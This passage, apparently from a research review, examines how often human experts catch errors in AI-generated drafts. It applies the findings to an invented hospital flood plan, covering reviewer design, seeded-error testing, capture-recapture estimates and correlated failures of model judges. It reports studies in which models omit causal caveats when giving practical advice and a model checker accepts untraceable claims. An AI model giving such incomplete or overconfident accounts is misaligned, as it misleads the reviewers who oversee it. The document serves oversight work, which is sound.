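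Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes people who kept a first answer that the AI agreed with. The comparison between groups is more useful and suggests that training can help. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for this, but it can't show which part of their education made the difference. Matching the shape of a wing is also much simpler than judging an intelligence report.

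Researchers have theorized about how AI drafts affect engineers' reviews but have measured little. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an engineer who starts from an AI-generated hazard analysis will tend to look for the kinds of hazard already listed, spend most of the time verifying what is there, and doubt any hazard the AI left out. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also allow less time for review. In Siddique's model these effects multiply, so if three of them each left an engineer with 80% of the ability to find missing hazards, 51% would remain.

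The mechanisms are plausible, and they would produce the omissions that a reference-based check can't find. But Siddique only estimates that 60% to 70% of effort goes into verification. The nearest measurement the paper cites is from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

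Nobody seems to have measured how often intelligence analysts catch a model's mistakes. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test with a sample of ten, in which experts judged deliberately deceptive cyber threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users. Officials did catch the error about the Chinese ship's cargo, but only when aircraft were already in the air, and a single case doesn't show how often reviewers catch such errors.

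*EduPanel* (2026) measured false alarms as well as error detection. Researchers altered some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings.

| Study | Task | Response to wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Doctors edited replies to patients | Caught about 33% of faulty drafts |
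| *EduPanel* | Experts checked ratings of teaching videos | Caught 44% of errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists rated mammograms | Gave the right rating in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians answered dermatology questions | Kept 65% of their own right answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets identified aircraft | Followed wrong advice about 8% of the time |

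The bottom two results look better partly because the task was easier. Those participants had already given an answer and only had to stick to it, whereas the doctors who edited drafts had to notice that something was wrong. Committing to an answer first may itself protect people, which is why some organisations have reviewers judge a question before they see the model's answer.

### What changes the catch rate

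Expertise helps, but not reliably. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. However, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study of computer-aided cancer detection that found the opposite. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled. Skilled readers have more correct judgements that the software can change to wrong ones. For the flood plan, knowing the particular building probably matters more than seniority.

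Time pressure in the pathology study made errors larger but not more frequent. Half the assessments had a ten-second countdown, and experts made 19 harmful reversals with it and 19 without. But with the countdown, the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, and experts in general moved further towards the AI's figure. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown. A hospital reviewer with a long plan due the next day faces similar pressure.

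Reviewers are also less likely to correct an error when doing so takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction required extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Looking up the lift's load limit in an attached document takes a minute, but confirming that the north entrance is wide enough for a bed means going there to measure it. Small errors are also harder to catch. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two.

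Rare errors may be the hardest to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, the remaining errors will become harder to find as models improve, and a catch rate measured on a draft with many mistakes will overestimate the share that reviewers catch in a draft with few.

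A large lung pathology trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), is more reassuring. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist adopted the error and did worse as a result. The other 108 errors were not all caught, since the 12 exclude cases where the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. Even so, rare errors clearly don't always get past expert reviewers.

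*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident wording makes reviewers less careful, although this suspicion is common and plausible. There is better evidence about explanations. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite one study in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors, and another in which visual explanations failed to protect clinicians from biased advice. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an answer.

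### Experts still do better with AI on average

Experts can still benefit from working with a model. In two 2026 meta-analyses cited by Bokov and colleagues, clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and journals' tendency to publish positive results may have inflated it. In the lung pathology trial, accuracy improved more often than it fell, and it fell in only 0.6% of observations.

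Some trials found almost no benefit from access to a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The model, GPT-4, is now very old, but the pattern has reappeared since.

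These averages show whether a model helps an expert, but the hospital also needs to know whether an expert improves on the model. The counts in the CORA results imply that CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who reviewed them, so accepting every answer without review would have given a higher score.

The CORA result is a poor argument for dropping expert review from the flood plan. The answers to the CORA questions were in textbooks, which a model can search better than a physician who isn't allowed to consult them. The hospital's reviewers can consult the site drawings, and some reviewers know facts that aren't in any document.

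### From a diagnosis to a long plan

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A physician in such a trial faces one question at a time and usually has an opinion about the answer. A reviewer of the flood plan reads 200 statements, has no prior opinion about most of them, and must also notice what is missing. A wrong premise on page 3 may only become dangerous on page 20. These differences should make the catch rate lower than in the trials.

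Qualified readers do miss errors in long documents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing with invented cases that neither the lawyer who submitted it nor the trial court caught. The court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later overturned. Peer reviewers at leading conferences have also missed invented references in papers. These examples don't show how often reviewers miss such inventions, because nobody counts the ones they remove.

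Other differences favour the hospital. Its reviewers have days instead of minutes, can ask colleagues, and can divide the plan so that a pharmacist reads the doses and an engineer reads the sections on lifts and power. Its acceptance rules also require a named person to check each critical statement against its source, which is more demanding than looking for anything odd in the plan. But the physicians in the CORA study also judged whether cited passages supported an answer, and they still accepted wrong answers. The rule therefore works only if the person checks that the passage establishes the whole statement, including its conditions.

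If 1% of the critical statements in a draft are wrong, the hospital needs to catch 97% of those errors. No group of experts in these studies came close to that rate. Even if software had already caught 80% of the errors, reviewers would have to catch about 83% of the rest, which would probably be harder to catch.

In the earlier example, two errors passed the software check: the outdated bed count and the statement about the east ramp without its height limit. If a reviewer has a one in three chance of catching each error, as in the study of message drafts, and the chances are independent, the reviewer will miss both 44% of the time and catch both 11% of the time. In practice, the bed count would be easier to catch, because the head of nursing probably knows that intensive care has 16 beds. The statement about the ramp comes with a genuine passage about that ramp, and a reviewer who sees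 "east ramp" in both may not read as far as "only below 3.6 metres".

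## Organising expert review so that it catches more

Telling reviewers to be careful probably won't help them catch many more errors. The hospital has more control over who reviews the flood plan, what they see first and how many statements each reviewer judges. Researchers have tested some of these choices on text from language models. For others, the best evidence comes from older work on autopilots, X-ray screening and drug checks.

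### Choosing reviewers who can stop the plan

People seem to resist automation bias better when they know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. But expertise is not enough, since the doctors who edited replies to patients were also doing familiar work and missed most of the errors.

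For the flood plan, the reviewers also have to know the building. But the person who knows a subject best is often also responsible for the reference document. The facilities manager, for example, approved the site drawings and may accept any statement that matches them. Each critical statement therefore needs another reviewer who did not write or approve its source, such as a night nurse who uses the east lift or an engineer from a different hospital. Nobody who wrote the prompts or edited the draft should approve it.

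Any reviewer must be able to stop the plan without the drafter's consent. The hospital should put this in writing before the review starts, because a reviewer who objects the day before a deadline will be under pressure to give in.

### Giving reviewers the source text

Each reviewer gets the whole plan, to read in order, and a table of its statements. These rows are invented.

| Statement in the draft | Class | Passage from the reference set | Statements that depend on it |
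|---|---|---|---|
| "Ambulances can use the east ramp." | Critical | "Ambulances may use the east ramp, but only below 3.6 metres." Flood levels, second edition, page 4 | 14 |
| "The contractor can send six ambulances within an hour." | Critical | None found | 9 |
| "The site office keeps the printed copies." | Minor | "Printed plans: site office." Ward handbook, page 31 | 0 |

The table should contain the passages themselves, because people often don't follow links. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this, and a study in which people engaged more with evidence they could open inside the page.

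*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of supporting information for checking AI-generated answers. In the study, 162 members of the public judged answers about three wildlife articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a language model's explanation. The catch and false alarm rates below were calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

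| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, so it doesn't show how many errors people missed because of the explanations. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so more neutral explanations might do less harm. When the answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article did best, although their lead over the group with paragraphs could be due to chance. The flood plan's reviewers can have a passage beside each statement, and the whole document open when a statement combines several passages.

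Reviewers need source text, and a better-worded justification does not replace it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models and found that adding outside information to a justification helped raters spot wrong answers, while rephrasing it or adding well-calibrated confidence did not. Most of the raters were language models, but a small human study supported the result. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), search results helped people detect hallucinations but lowered their opinion of the system. The hospital therefore shouldn't choose a review tool based on how much its reviewers like it.

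A genuine passage can still mislead, as it did the physicians who saw CORA's citations. One remedy is to have reviewers underline the words in the passage that establish each part of a statement. A reviewer who did this for the east ramp would reach "only below 3.6 metres" and find nothing in the draft to match it. The model should not do the underlining. In *HoT* (2025), a model's highlights let 63 students check answers about 15 seconds faster but also made them more inclined to believe an answer, and they recognised only 55% of the wrong answers as wrong.

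### When to show the checker's flags

Flags direct attention to likely errors, but many are wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags on a model's medical answers. Of these, 284 marked real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. Most of the others came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

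The evidence on how people react to signals of a model's reliability is mixed. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In their own experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had only small effects on trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying factuality scores raised trust in the model. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that disclaimers and highlighting made people less likely to adopt a model's numerical estimate outright, but warns that such results may not carry over to other tasks.

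A mistaken "verified" label may do more harm than a false alarm. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models false notes about code the models were auditing. A false assurance that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A false alarm that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. The experiment didn't involve human auditors, but they too have more reason to investigate an alarm than an assurance. A model's assurances can easily be wrong. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a model that checked scientific papers accepted 19 of 53 claims that people could not trace to their stated source.

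For critical statements, the hospital should hide the checker's verdicts until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, then show them so that the reviewer can reconsider. For other statements, reviewers need the flags from the start, because the flags determine which statements they read. The table should never mark a statement as verified just because the software passed it.

### Answering before reading the draft

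Older research on AI advice found that people relied on it less when they had to decide before seeing it. The evidence from language models is weaker. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a GPT-4 system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Overall scores were 85% for those who saw it first and 82% for those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

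This is a poor test of error detection, because the model's advice was usually good and the researchers planted no mistakes in it. The physicians in the CORA study had also answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. But Everett and colleagues did find that when the prompt included a physician's three diagnoses, all three appeared in the model's own list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it didn't. This happened even though the model was instructed to analyse the case independently first. If the hospital wants a model's opinion as well, it should keep the reviewers' answers out of the prompt.

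Having reviewers of the flood plan answer questions before they read the draft is still worthwhile, because it takes little time. They can't answer 200 questions in advance, but they can answer the few that the critical statements depend on. A head of nursing who has just written that intensive care has 16 beds will easily notice the draft's figure of 12.

There is less evidence for requiring reviewers to answer questions during the review. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. People who had to identify the assumptions behind each step accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions. But they did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions, and an analysis adjusting for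 differences between participants and tasks suggested they judged the drafts less accurately. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to which questions worked better.

### Two reviewers, rotation and workload

Two reviewers, like two software judges, help most when they miss different errors, but colleagues rarely work independently. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms alone or in pairs, one after the other. When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than someone working alone, and the pair found more targets but raised more false alarms. When the second person could see the marks, that person searched for less time but raised fewer false alarms, and the pair still found more targets than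 one person did.

Cymek also describes an older document-checking experiment, in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable. In two aviation studies, pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. None of this work used language model output, but the document experiment closely resembles a plan review.

Hospitals already double-check medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. Staff may also skip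 most of the steps. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, they carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

The hospital should therefore have both reviewers submit their verdicts before either sees the other's. Two independent reviewers would each need to catch 59% of the critical errors left after the software check, instead of the 83% needed from a single reviewer. Even 59% is well above the one third that doctors caught when editing replies.

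None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers, so the evidence for it is indirect. The document experiment suggests that people check less carefully when they work with a reliable colleague, so changing the pairs for each plan could help, as long as one member of each pair knows the building.

The evidence for limiting workload is also indirect. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists high workload, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks. This doesn't establish how many statements a reviewer can safely check in one sitting. The hospital could start with 15 critical statements and lower that number if reviewers miss more seeded errors towards the end of a sitting.

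### Dividing the time between statements

The invented schedule below starts from the earlier example, in which software flagged 27 of the 200 statements, four of them critical. The 2.4 minutes per statement is the average from the VeriFact study.

| Task | Reviewers' total time |
|---|---|
| List what the plan must contain and answer the main questions, before seeing the draft | 3 hours |
| Two people separately check all 30 critical statements, at 5 minutes each | 5 hours |
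| One person checks the other 23 flagged statements | 55 minutes |
| One person checks a random 30 of the remaining 147 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Read the whole plan in order and compare it with the list | 3 hours |
| Settle disagreements and recheck corrections | 2 hours |

This comes to about 15 hours, shared among perhaps five people. Reviewing only what the software flags would be quicker but riskier. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by also reviewing some unflagged cases. There were some types of error the AI could not detect, however well it worked. The combined approach was more vulnerable to failed corrections than to missed flags, because flagged cases got no further review.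 The hospital should therefore have someone recheck each correction.

A sample mainly shows whether the rest of the draft has many errors. A random sample of 30 from the 147 remaining statements has a 97% chance of including at least one error if 15 of the 147 are wrong, but only a 37% chance if two are wrong. If the sample contains a major error, reviewers should therefore check every remaining major statement. A hospital that has the time should check all 147, which would take about six hours.

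Software should pick the sample, because a person may choose the statements that are easiest to check. It can include a larger share of statements with numbers or conditions. Of the 59 entries with real hallucinations in the cardiology audit, 42% had a wrong numerical threshold, 24% had the wrong strength or logic for a recommendation, and only 10% had an invented attribution.

### Searching for what is missing

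*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If AI-written plans are similar, reviewers who check only what is written will miss omissions, the more common problem.

The reviewers should list the required contents in several ways, because each exposes different gaps. Going through the building ward by ward reminds them to include the dialysis patients. Following one ventilated patient from bed to ambulance reminds them of the portable oxygen and the nurse who has to travel with it. Going through the day hour by hour raises the question of who can order an evacuation at three in the morning, and records of past drills show what people forgot. Someone then writes the page number beside each item that the plan covers, and the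 items without a number are the omissions.

Models also tend to omit doubts about their own recommendations. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed out this limitation in at least 91.7% of responses when asked for an academic assessment, but in at most 18.3% when asked for practical advice. A single request to reconsider the causal relationships restored this caution in at least 71.4% of cases.

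A flood plan might recommend evacuating early because wards evacuated early in the last flood had fewer injuries, without mentioning that those wards had the healthiest patients. For each claim like this, reviewers should ask what else could explain the result. They can also ask a model the same question in a separate step, and treat its answers as leads to investigate.

### Recording verdicts and settling disagreements

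For each statement, the review record should hold the reviewer's name, the answer they gave before reading the draft, the passage they consulted, their verdict and the reason for it, the start and finish times, and any change to the text. The type of error is also worth recording because it shows which earlier safeguard failed. In the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, physicians sort the errors they find into seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations and contradictions. The record should also list the statements that nobody reviewed.

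Reviewers who disagree should first compare the passages they used, rather than vote. One porter who has seen the east ramp under water is better evidence than two managers who have read that it stays dry. If the reviewers still disagree, they should treat the dispute like a conflict between two documents and take a measurement. If time runs out, a senior person who wasn't involved in the draft should decide what the plan will assume, and the objection should stay in the record.

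### When a sign-off becomes a formality

Very short review times are the easiest warning sign to measure. Someone who approves 30 critical statements in five minutes has spent an average of ten seconds on each, less than half the time that Irons and colleagues' fastest group needed for questions about a news article. Long times are less informative, because a reviewer can leave the page open while doing something else.

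A reviewer who never rejects anything is another warning sign. In the flood example, eight of the 27 flags mark real errors, so a reviewer who clears all 27 has approved eight mistakes. If a draft is very good, the reviewer may be right to reject nothing, and only seeded errors can show whether they would have noticed a problem.

The number of edits can also be a misleading measure of how carefully a draft was checked. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between sections. A reviewer can reformat and rearrange a draft without checking its facts, so the hospital should count changes to facts separately. Asking the model questions is not a reliable sign of scrutiny either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational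 Language Models* (2026), some people who relied too much on the model hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted its answer.

### What the law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like the Act's logging duties, these rules don't apply yet and probably won't cover the flood plan.

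*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act places the explicit duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the wrong party, the provider. The bias depends partly on workload, training and the working environment, which the organisation using the system controls. A provider might respond to the duty by adding a warning to the instructions.

Oversight rules can also make reviewers take the blame for errors that hardly anyone would have caught. Irons and colleagues note that policies in law, research and healthcare already make users responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated answers. If the hospital gives one pharmacist an afternoon to check 200 statements, the pharmacist's signature is weak evidence that the statements are accurate and mostly identifies who will be blamed for errors.

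The Act requires effective oversight, which a signature alone doesn't provide. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that providers must check whether their measures work, and that organisations using the system plausibly share this duty where they control the causes of the bias. On that reading, the pharmacist's impossible workload counts against the hospital.

This reading is sensible but would be hard to enforce. A single missed error rarely proves automation bias, so a court would probably depend on experts to examine the conditions of the review, including its time stamps. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that pressure to avoid the bias could make people reject too much correct output. The hospital could then still be disputing a sound flood plan when the river rises.

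## Measuring what gets through and deciding whether to use the plan

Nobody can count the errors that every check has missed, so the hospital has to estimate how many there are. It can plant errors and see how many the checks miss, or compare the errors two reviewers found independently. Once the plan is in use, drills and real floods will expose some of the remaining errors.

### Planting realistic errors

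A seeded error is a known mistake that someone adds to a draft before the checks begin. If the checks find 45 of 50 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate is 90%. The estimate is only useful if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

Seeded errors are best modeled on mistakes from the hospital's earlier drafts. Someone who isn't reviewing the plan can imitate those mistakes by dropping a condition, using a figure from an expired document or leaving out a group of patients. That person should also change everything that depends on the false statement. Otherwise, reviewers may notice a contradiction that a real hallucination would not have caused. Some seeded errors should come with a genuine passage that seems to support them.

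Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether reviewers would catch errors in radiotherapy plans. They used automated planning software, not a language model, to produce plans for 20 prostate cancer patients, and deliberately entered wrong data for five. Half of the patients were difficult cases, so the reviewers had other problems to find. Five physicists reviewed the plans without knowing which errors the test was about.

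The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and flagged no correct ones. They did much worse on margins, the extra tissue around the target that also receives the dose. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed every wrong one. The other three caught them all but flagged 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct cases. A hospital should therefore measure catch rates and false alarm rates separately for each type of error.

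The plans with wrong margins still met their dose targets, because the software measured the dose against the wrong margin. A wrong flood level could mislead reviewers in the same way.

One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them after the researchers drew attention to them. Reviewers should therefore not know which kinds of error to expect, and each test needs new kinds. The hospital should count an error as caught only when someone acts on it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist noticed every planted error and said so aloud, but was distracted and approved all the scans.

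A seeded error that stays in the plan could hurt someone. The person who plants the errors should keep a list of them, and software should check the final text against that list before anyone approves the plan. Seeding a copy of an old plan is safer still, provided reviewers treat it as seriously as a new one.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the hospital plants n errors and the checks find them all. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as

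m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the checks catch all 60 seeded errors, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 5%, because a process that misses one error in 20 would still find all 60 about 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to 1%, the hospital would need to seed 299 errors and catch them all. If the checks missed three of 60, the observed miss rate would be 5%, but the true rate could be about 12%.

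A 5% miss rate would be much better than the reviewers achieved in most of the studies described earlier. But if a draft contained ten real errors and each had a 5% chance of getting past the checks, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one did.

The hospital shouldn't put all 60 seeded errors in a single 200-statement plan, because people may catch errors more easily when they are common. Five errors in each of 12 drafts would be more realistic. The results become less precise when the hospital divides them by type. With five types and 12 seeded errors of each, catching all 12 errors of one type would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 22% for that type.

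### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers can provide an estimate without any planted errors, as long as they work separately. The method comes from biology, where Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. If one reviewer found half of the errors that the other found, that reviewer probably found about half of all the errors. The number that both missed is then roughly

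missed ≈ ab / s

where a is the number of errors that only the first reviewer found, b is the number that only the second found, and s is the number that both found.

Suppose the head of nursing finds seven errors in the flood plan and an outside engineer finds six, including four of the same ones. Together they have found nine, and the formula suggests that they missed 1.5 (3 × 2 / 4). That looks reassuringly precise, but Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, show that the simple formula can mislead when the numbers are small. If every possible total is equally likely beforehand, the average number missed is

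(a + 1)(b + 1) / (s − 2)

provided that s is at least three. For the flood plan, this gives six missed errors, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so one pair of reviews says almost nothing about how many errors are left. The method works better on several plans together. If the same pair find 40 and 35 errors across many plans, with 30 in common, the estimate is 2.4 missed errors with a standard deviation of 2.

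Both formulas assume that every error is equally easy to find. But two reviewers are likely to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

False alarms can instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works this out for the case where one list is complete and correct. If only eight of the ten items on the other list are real, the estimated total will be 25% too high. The hospital should therefore settle which finds are real errors before it estimates the total.

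### The flood plan after every check

In the invented flood plan, ten of the 200 statements are wrong, and the software checker misses 20% of errors. Suppose that reviewers then catch 65% of the errors that reach them. Each error has a 7% chance of surviving both checks (0.2 × 0.35), so the chance that at least one of the ten survives is

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Errors that pass the checker may be harder for people to catch because they look well supported. If reviewers catch only 35% of them, each error has a 13% chance of getting past both the checker and the reviewers, and the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 75%. The 65% and 35% catch rates are close to results from physicians using CORA. When CORA was wrong, they kept about 65% of their own correct answers overall, and about 35% when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. These rates are only a rough guide to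 how well staff would review a plan.

The hospital set separate limits for each severity class, so it needs a separate result for each. The table assumes that 5% of the statements in each class are wrong and that errors are independent.

| Class | Limit | If reviewers catch 65% | If reviewers catch 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 critical statements | 1% chance of any error | 10% | 18% |
| 70 major statements | 10% chance of any error | 22% | 37% |
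| 100 minor statements | Two errors on average | 0.35 errors | 0.65 errors |

Only the minor statements meet their limit. The hospital's rules require two people to check each critical statement. If they miss errors independently, the second check lowers the chance of a critical error to about 4% or 12%, which is still too high.

### Why layers fail together

The calculation depends on how well reviewers catch the errors that the checker missed. People often use the reviewers' catch rate on all errors instead, which assumes that the two layers fail independently. Suppose the checker misses 20% of errors, and reviewers catch 65% of all errors but none of those the checker missed. Then 20% of errors survive, instead of the 7% expected under independence, and the chance that at least one of the ten errors remains is 89%.

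Layers can share a source, such as the outdated bed register, or a cue, such as a genuine passage about the right ramp. If the layers are language models, they may also have learned the same mistakes in training. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both will be wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for independent judges.

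Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that a group is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In their main group of ten judges, ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

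Using different models can still help. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that teams of models from different companies gave better medical advice than models from one company reviewing their own work. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. This fits the other results, because two judges' errors can be correlated without being identical.

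The hospital can measure how much the layers overlap by putting each seeded error through the whole process and recording which layer catches it. If 12 of 60 errors get past the checker and reviewers catch five of those 12, the reviewers' catch rate to use in the calculation is 42%, regardless of how many of the other 48 they catch. This figure is imprecise because it is based on only 12 errors, so the hospital should report that number with it.

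### Studies of a whole chain

Few studies have followed errors from a model through to the final document, and the main ones concern medical consultations and notes. No such study appears to exist for a real evacuation plan, hazard analysis or military plan. Even on hallucination in healthcare, only five of the 21 sources in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical.

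The most useful evidence from everyday work comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for advice. The advice was actively harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 of them, so harmful advice reached the final notes in 4.6% of the consultations reviewed. Follow-up found no patients who suffered as a result. Some of the harm ratings were debatable, since one reviewer contributed ten of the 37 classed as major.

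This chain had no automated check between the model and the clinician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a chain with such a check in 60 simulated consultations. Google's system interviewed an actor playing a patient, while a separate guardrail program checked that the system gave no personal medical advice. The system then drafted a diagnosis and treatment plan for a physician to edit and approve. Independent experts were satisfied with the overall result in 68% of cases, compared with 43% when nurse practitioners or physician assistants did the interview and the draft, and 35% when less experienced physicians did them.

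The overseeing physicians needed about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full consultations in an earlier study. But their edits improved the diagnosis in only 7% of cases and made it worse in 22%. Experts approved of the final decision in only half of the cases. The clinicians in the comparison groups were working in an unfamiliar format, so the study probably underestimates how well they normally perform. The guardrail program checked for forbidden advice rather than false statements, so even this study doesn't measure the combination of safeguards that the hospital plans to use.

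Evidence on whether AI drafts save time is mixed. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians rated AI drafts about as good as their own reports but saved no time, because they still had to verify everything. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-generated note. Reviewing the flood plan takes about 15 hours, and the hospital should add the time needed to prepare the reference set and correct the draft before deciding whether the model saves any work.

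### How accurate people are without a model

A model's error rate should be compared with that of staff working without it. In the Kenyan clinics, physicians found safety concerns in 37% of the notes that clinicians had written before asking for advice. The model's advice fully or partly reduced a risk in 118 consultations, while clinicians adopted harmful advice in 67. Clinicians also ignored useful guidance in 362 consultations, so the model could have helped more often.

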